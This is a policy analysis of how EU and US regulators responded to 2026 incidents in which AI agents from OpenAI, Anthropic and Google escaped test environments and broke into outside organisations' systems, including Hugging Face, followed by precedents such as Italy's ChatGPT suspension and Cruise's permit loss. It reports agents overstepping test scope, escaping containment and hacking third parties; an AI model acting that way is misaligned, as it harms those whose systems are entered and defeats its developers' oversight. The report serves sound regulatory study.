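The Commission began by questioning developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on August 29 that the AI Office had sent them formal requests. More than 30 providers received the requests, according to Soares, and Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent outside testing, and monitoring after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on October 9 that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

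On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was conducting a narrower inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent requests that the companies had to answer. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin that day that requests had gone out, but did not name any company. The same day, the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

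These accounts of the EU inquiry do not mention Google, although it disclosed a similar breach on September 18. Soares reported that one of Google's Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing credentials that it believed were within the test's scope.

On December 4, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. They said the Commission had wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether any of the affected organisations were based in the EU. As of December 6, the Commission had confirmed much less. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI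 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A formal investigation would not be a finding of guilt, and it might take a long time. The Commission issued its first fine under its law on online platforms to the social network X, almost two years after opening the case.

### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

The companies' best defence is that the Act regulates products. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu adds that a company becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market, so all the duties in that part of the Act, including incident reporting, appear to depend on a release.

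Most of the attacking agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell considers it a stretch to treat an agent as "put into service" because it escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less definite, telling Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

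The Commission has given two replies that are somewhat inconsistent. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks, including the risk of losing control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, the duties apply throughout testing. But an anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

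The lifecycle argument has more support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Under one of the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, providers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". That wording would make little sense if incidents during development could not count. The companies can answer that recitals do not create obligations, and that a model may be on sale and under further development at the same time.

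The escape argument is more intuitive, but its legal basis is weak. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment. A rule based on escape would also apply only after the damage, so the AI Office could punish a developer whose test environment had failed but could not order another developer to fix a faulty one in time.

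*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Another recital partly supports this view. It excludes a provider's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exclusion could therefore fail to apply to a model that helps to build the next commercial model, because that work could be essential to a product, or to a model that breaks into a stranger's account, because that could affect the stranger's rights.

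The Commission may not need to win the argument about unreleased models, because the remaining attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market before the tests, the exemption for research on models "prior to their being placed on the market" no longer covered it. OpenAI might say that Sol played a minor part, or that the test used a version without the normal safeguards. Either point could reduce a fine, but neither would bring Sol back under the exemption.

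Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would also avoid some of the arguments over Article 3(49), because the Commission would have to show that OpenAI did not properly assess and reduce a systemic risk, rather than prove that the breach caused one of the four listed harms. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed would be useful evidence.

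Anthropic's position is harder to judge. Its models entered three organisations' systems, and the Commission asked about European victims, which suggests that it did not know where the organisations were based. If all three were outside the EU, the official's argument about an effect on the EU market would be much weaker.

Academics had noticed the difficulty well before the breaches. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned that the law could apply to research and that, in many cases, it did not account for how researchers work. The paper focused mostly on the risk that ordinary researchers would face unexpected obligations, whereas the events of 2026 raised the concern that the most dangerous tests might face none.

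### What an investigation could achieve

Withdrawal from the market is the Commission's strongest power, but it is poorly suited to this case because OpenAI deactivated the main research model in July and had never put it on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can say they have shut one model down and are using another. Pandit thinks it is more important to ask which powers could prevent future incidents, and suggests restricting models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

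Such a restriction would directly address the July failure and be easier to check than a general promise to test responsibly. But an order about internal testing would immediately raise the dispute over the research exemption, probably in court.

Victims can separately seek compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which Gori also discussed with Soares. Under the directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want an incident to happen, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it. If authorities did examine this, OpenAI's missed warnings would matter a great deal.

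Virkkunen maintains that existing law is adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some members of the European Parliament had warned earlier, when Anthropic's powerful Mythos model appeared, that EU rules were inadequate for such systems, Agence Europe reported. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, thinks the AI Office has sufficient powers but needs more political backing, money and technical expertise to use them.

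The office is small for a body that is supposed to supervise every frontier developer selling in Europe. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen around then that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported. An investigation limited to breaches that companies have admitted would do little about the unreported ones.

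Binding commitments may be the most realistic outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise stronger isolation for their tests and a lower threshold for reporting incidents, and the Commission could make those promises enforceable. The companies would avoid a fine, and the Commission would gain influence over internal testing without needing a court to decide whether the Act gives it that authority.

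## The US executive order on government review before release

No American statute gives an agency the European Commission's power to demand a frontier developer's documents, test its model and have it withdrawn. The closest equivalent is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models and sets no penalty for those that decline. The order came more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the July breaches. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission in late May, but the company did not describe those events in detail until August.

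### The model that prompted the order

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. The White House began to change course because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public over safety concerns. Mythos belonged to a new class of models that can find security flaws in software very quickly. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing by early May to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

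On May 20 Axios reported that a draft order would ask developers to share such models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* described a leaked draft that said "up to 90 days", a much weaker request because it sets a maximum instead of a minimum. Both versions would have been voluntary for developers.

Trump was due to sign the draft in the Oval Office on May 21, in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Lawfare reported that phone calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders led him to cancel. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. A narrower concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, and Lawfare found this concern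 more revealing.

Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30. The review was voluntary in both versions. Section 3 sets up the review. Frazier and a co-writer, also in Lawfare, called the section "conspicuously hands-off" and compared it to a "kick the tires" period that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. Opponents were therefore probably worried more about what later officials might do with the text than about what it required.

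### How the review works on paper

The review applies to a "covered frontier model", which agencies designate because of its advanced cyber capabilities. Under the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the score at which a model counts as covered.
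2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
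4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until August 1, to set this up with other agencies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision on coverage, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

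A threshold based on capability is more direct than the one in California's SB 53, which uses computing power as a proxy. But a developer can estimate its own computing power, while it has to ask the government whether a model meets the order's threshold because the test is classified. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

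The order counts the 30-day window for government access back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. News reports usually describe the window as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to launch a model on October 1 and give partners access three weeks earlier, the government's access could begin on August 11, 51 days before the public launch. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage can last.

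Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many frontier models in federal systems could also attract attackers. The order provides no new money for this work.

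The order also does not require anyone to report an incident. The nearest provision, in section 4, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That clearly covers a criminal who uses an agent to break into a bank's computers, but it is much less useful against a developer whose agents attack someone without instructions, because the criminal laws still require proof of intent.

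### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could work together to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. The government announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline and one day after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents.

The clearinghouse handles software flaws, and the order does not assign it to collect reports about the behaviour of AI agents. It could still help after an incident by giving developers an obvious place to report previously unknown flaws that their models had discovered. House Democrats asked OpenAI about such flaws in August.

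The legal basis for this sharing is fragile. According to a court filing by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a senior official had said that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate passed a temporary extension to December 11. Rand Paul, whose committee is responsible for the law, refused to advance a longer renewal without unrelated policy changes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had also not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

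### A framework that companies could read but not keep

The White House met its August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework, which is supposed to turn the order's outline into a working procedure. An official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) without describing the contents. On August 4 the White House went through the text with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that these included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Nvidia also sent staff.

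The public has not seen the document, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to Axios.

| Subject | Executive order | Framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with no restrictions once released |
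| Reviewers | Several agencies, with the NSA director deciding coverage | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Security during review | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Incident reports | None | No process for public reporting |

The review excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves a large gap, since a downloaded model with strong hacking skills is harder to control than one that runs only on a company's servers. But even if the review covered open models, it would have limited effect on the strongest ones, many of which come from China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

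The definition of a covered model also seems to have become vaguer. The order provided for a measurable, though secret, threshold, but Axios reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified benchmark may make the definition precise for the few developers that officials choose to brief.

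Companies had proposed changes to an earlier draft. At the August meeting they could read the final version but not scan or photograph it. A month later they were largely relying on memory, which probably made it hard for their lawyers to advise them on the rules. They still had basic questions about how to approach the government and who would review the models.

An official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Classifying the benchmark makes sense, because a published test would show attackers which skills the government worries about and help developers train models to score just below the threshold. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on confidentiality, the length of the review or the selection of partners.

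More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, since the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Many of those companies are unlikely to build a covered model soon, but a small developer that is catching up would have to decide how to build and sell its next model without knowing whether it faced a month of review.

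On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis, and it sued on September 1. The government soon released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost entirely redacted. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who had received the briefing on the Hugging Face breach, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, were involved in the discussions.

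The secrecy also affects the states. SB 53 would let California accept an equivalent federal standard, but the framework is a poor candidate because it has no process for public reporting and California officials may not have read it.

The White House had still not released the framework in mid-October. At that time, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

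### Who takes part and which models officials have reviewed

The government has not published a list of participants. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, which would make OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia the most likely members. The arrangement is voluntary, so a company that agreed to it at the meeting is not obliged to hand over its next model.

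There is no official list of reviewed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through some form of government review in June and early July, before the framework existed. In late July OpenAI was seeking approval for a more powerful model, and in September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach its highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Astra should qualify as a covered frontier model if any model does, but the designation is not public. A later section covers whether these reviews delayed any release.

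The identities of the trusted partners are also secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Early access to a model that finds software flaws helps a company defend its own networks, and could give it an advantage over rivals left off the list.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

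The federal government was testing frontier models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, let NIST receive major new models before and after their public release. In early May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). Meta was not among these five companies.

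The same article argues that such agreements act as a checkpoint in practice, though not in law, because a serious developer cannot easily ignore them. That may be true as far as a developer's reputation is concerned, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so customers and legislators could not use the results to judge a release.

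The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a modest role. The lead agencies must consult NIST's director, among other officials, when they design the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST's director about whether a particular model is covered. The order does not name CAISI.

The order asks companies to submit models voluntarily, whereas OpenAI wanted CAISI testing to be mandatory for the most powerful models. Its strategy paper, as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, also called for independent audits and whistleblower protections. Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step".

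The NSA has experts in offensive hacking and can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real attacks, but it also has an interest in using powerful hacking tools. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. A civilian tester with no operational use for the models would be easier to trust when it judged one too dangerous to release.

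### Whether a voluntary review is really a licence

The order does not create a licence, meaning permission that a company must obtain before it can legally do something. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) concluded that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so.

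Critics of the order point to what the administration did in the weeks after the signing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. It lifted the controls on June 30. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

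The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In this account, the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. When OpenAI received its request two weeks later, it could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

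The think tank is left-leaning, but the argument also has support on the right. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the testing programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and saw the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The administration's benchmark and framework were not due until August 1, so neither Anthropic's suspension nor OpenAI's limited preview followed the order's procedure. The Commerce Department acted under a different legal authority, and OpenAI responded to a direct request. Both could have happened without the order. This makes the order less powerful than its critics suggest, but it is little reassurance to developers.

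The disclaimer does not protect them from such actions, because it limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Just Security's prediction about the courts applies to a permit system with no plausible statutory basis, but an official who invokes export-control law can at least point to a statute, even if Congress wrote it for another purpose.

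Companies also have reasons to cooperate that involve no threat. A source told Axios that the framework relies on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The government is also a large potential customer. OpenAI objected to the government vetting its customers and said this should not become normal practice in the long run, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It is unlikely to have objected to testing itself, since it was asking for compulsory testing in June.

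The clearest test would be a developer that declined a request and released its model anyway, but none is publicly known to have done so. Until one does, it is reasonable to say that the government cannot block a launch under the order but has shown that it can use other means to make one very damaging for the developer. The second fact probably matters more to a company deciding whether to agree to a request.

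In some ways this arrangement is worse for developers than formal licensing. A licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right to appeal. The order includes no procedure for what happens after the 30 days. Jain, a policy expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised this problem with CIO Dive, asking whether the government would try to block a model if testing revealed a national security risk, or insist that the developer reduce the risk first.

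Unclear rules also make favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, but when the government suspended Anthropic's models, it had been in a legal fight with the company since February over whether to designate it a "supply chain risk". The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

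### What the review would have seen in July

The framework would probably have missed the July attack on Hugging Face even if it had been running then. The government's access under the order depends on a planned release, and most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to Axios, officials at the August meeting encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. By then a model may have been in internal use for months, and the July breaches happened during internal use.

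The remaining agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the series that the administration cleared for a broad launch on July 8. The agents broke into Hugging Face three days later. The break-in shows that officials can learn little from a review of a model's capabilities about whether its developer can contain it, since a model that passes the review can still escape from a badly built test environment. The officials did not necessarily make a mistake, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its test and customers would not receive the model in that form.

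During the 30-day review, developers are reportedly supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who uses it, which might help with containment. If OpenAI had applied similar restrictions to its research model throughout testing, the agents might have found it harder to get out, and staff might have noticed them sooner. But these protections appear to apply only during the month of review, and only to models that a developer has volunteered.

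### What the executive did after the breaches

The administration had seven weeks between the signing and OpenAI's disclosure to design its framework, and about ten days after the disclosure to change it. It did not add a process for public incident reports in that time, though the framework may include a confidential channel for them that the sources did not mention. On September 9, a White House official said only that work with the industry on implementation was continuing.

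The most visible response came at the end of September, in the same week as the Senate hearing on rogue agents. After meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also accepted outside assessments and agreed that an independent board committee at each company would review reports on its controls. CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) adds that the deal includes measures on biosecurity, which the June order had left out.

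These promises address the July failures more directly than the executive order does. An outside auditor could have found the route to the internet in OpenAI's test environment. A board committee that received regular reports might have asked why testing had resumed after the July 5 incident.

The administration announced no means of enforcing the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But a month earlier, the outside investigators had published their account of what OpenAI's agents did and why. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment a start.

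One critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The published accounts of the deal include no promise by the signatories to tell the government when a model escapes. A company could therefore keep all its promises without reporting the next breach, and officials could again learn of it from the victim, as they did in July.

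In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents. Unlike the executive order and the September commitment, these demands require the companies to respond. The commission issued them under its ordinary consumer-protection powers, which do not depend on the order or the commitment. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

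## AI services that regulators suspended

Regulators have forced several AI services offline, mostly under laws not written for frontier models. The two best-documented cases date from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT and California took Cruise's driverless cars off its roads. Italy acted 10 days after the triggering event, and California acted after 22 days. Both services were already in public use, which limits the cases' value as precedents for the July 2026 breaches.

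### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). On March 30 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order, which the other commissioners ratified on April 8. The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets an authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. It took effect on receipt and gave OpenAI 20 days to respond, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy.

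The Garante's press release cited the leak, but the order gave no reason for the urgency, as Antonio (2023) noted on an Italian mailing list that weekend. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records two further complaints, that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing kept young children from using it. All three complaints would have applied equally when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The leak seems to have affected the timing of the order more than its demands.

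OpenAI offered to meet on April 3, and its managers spoke to the commissioners by video two days later. On April 11 the Garante listed nine measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, for which it set a deadline of April 30. To return, OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
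- give people in Italy tools to object to the use of their data and to correct or erase false information about themselves
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest", rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data
- show the notice to Italian users and ask them their age when they first logged back in

None of the nine measures dealt with the fault that had leaked the conversations. The Garante also did not require OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the model, although the training data was one of its main objections.

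ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28 after about four weeks offline, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*. In response to the ban, OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

The other two measures, a public information campaign and a plan for verifying users' ages, were not due until May. The Garante later found that OpenAI had never carried out the required campaign. OpenAI disputed the findings against it, but the lapse is plausible because the company had a strong reason to meet the conditions for reopening and less reason to keep commitments due afterwards.

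In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. One violation was OpenAI's failure to notify the Garante of the March 20 leak. The GDPR requires such notice for most breaches of personal data, but the Garante learned of this one from the press.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the Garante was no longer the right authority to impose it. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, and should have led the case from then on. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten arguments and left the other nine undecided, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI had to report the leak or had a legal basis for its training data. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement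 in Europe* (2026), published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, misleadingly describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Italian decision.

Regulators could still order another emergency halt after the ruling. The judge noted that under Article 66 of the GDPR, a national authority can adopt provisional measures when it considers them urgent, even if another country's regulator leads the case.

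### What the block did to Italian programmers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used Italy's block to measure what happens when a government suddenly removes an AI tool. They followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italians' activity after the block with the change in Austria and France over the same days, so that anything affecting all three countries would cancel out.

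Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about 50% on the first two working days and then recovered. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, so the drop was roughly 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no affiliation.

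A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output. Without ChatGPT, less experienced users did more and better work and were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days, while experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). The economists suggest that beginners may lose time on faulty code because they can't recognise the faults, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT might simply have been a distraction.

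*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) examined the same block over four months and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that a few days are too short to capture work that cycles through design, coding and testing.

| Study | Programmers | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | About two weeks around the start of the block | Releases down about 50% for two days among affiliated users |
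| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change; beginners improved |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Productivity down 6.4%; beginners lost most |

The longer study is probably the better guide to a halt that lasts weeks, but none of these numbers is much use for estimating the effects of a halt today. When Italy suspended ChatGPT, the service was four months old, and rival tools such as GitHub Copilot stayed available there. Programmers in 2026 hand whole tasks to AI agents and would presumably lose far more if an authority switched the agents off.

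Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On its first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 points on a 100-point index. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher than expected that week. The searches do not prove that people got around the block, and the economists had no daily data on VPN use. Still, a national block has less effect on determined users than on casual ones, and determined users matter most if the concern is misuse.

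Investors may have reacted more strongly than programmers. During the block, shares in Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than shares in comparable European companies, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of a working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and others. The effect is surprisingly large for a month without one chatbot, and investors may have been pricing in the risk of further restrictions as well as the lost output.

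### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, was carrying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of them. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (*NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order*, Products Liability Law Reporter, 2024).

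A federal order already required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within one calendar day. Cruise filed that report and a follow-up after ten days, but neither disclosed the dragging, which it reported only the following month. The omission greatly changed how the crash looked, because the Cruise car caused the dragging, whereas a human driver had caused the first impact and the Cruise car could hardly have avoided the second.

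On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four regulations. The DMV's grounds were that the cars were unsafe for public use, that driverless testing posed an unreasonable risk, that the danger required an immediate suspension, and that Cruise had misrepresented "information related to safety". KQED reported that the DMV said the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise maintained that it had shared the material promptly.

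The DMV could act this quickly because Cruise needed a state permit to operate, so the department could suspend the permit without first persuading a judge that the company had broken the law. The suspension had no end date and would last until Cruise satisfied the department. The rules also allowed the DMV to suspend a permit solely because a company had misled it. No comparable rule applied to OpenAI when it did not answer House Democrats' questions.

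The federal reporting duty also helped because it depended on observable facts about a crash, such as whether the car had hit a pedestrian, so Cruise could not decide privately that the event was too minor to report. California's SB 53, by contrast, can leave that judgement to the AI developer. The crash report also gave investigators a record that they could later compare with what had happened.

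California's order applied only in California, but Cruise soon suspended driverless operations nationwide (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). About a month after the collision, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

The federal penalties took much longer. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, four of which it had amended, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Cruise later admitted to giving the agency a false record to influence its investigation and paid another $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

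Two million dollars is a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits was much more serious because it stopped the driverless service at once. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the driverless service had resumed. It cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market, so the suspension was probably one of several causes.

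### DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante used its emergency power again on January 30, 2025, this time against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The order followed an inquiry into the company's data practices, not a leak or accident. The authority had asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company stored it, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, two days after publicly announcing its questions.

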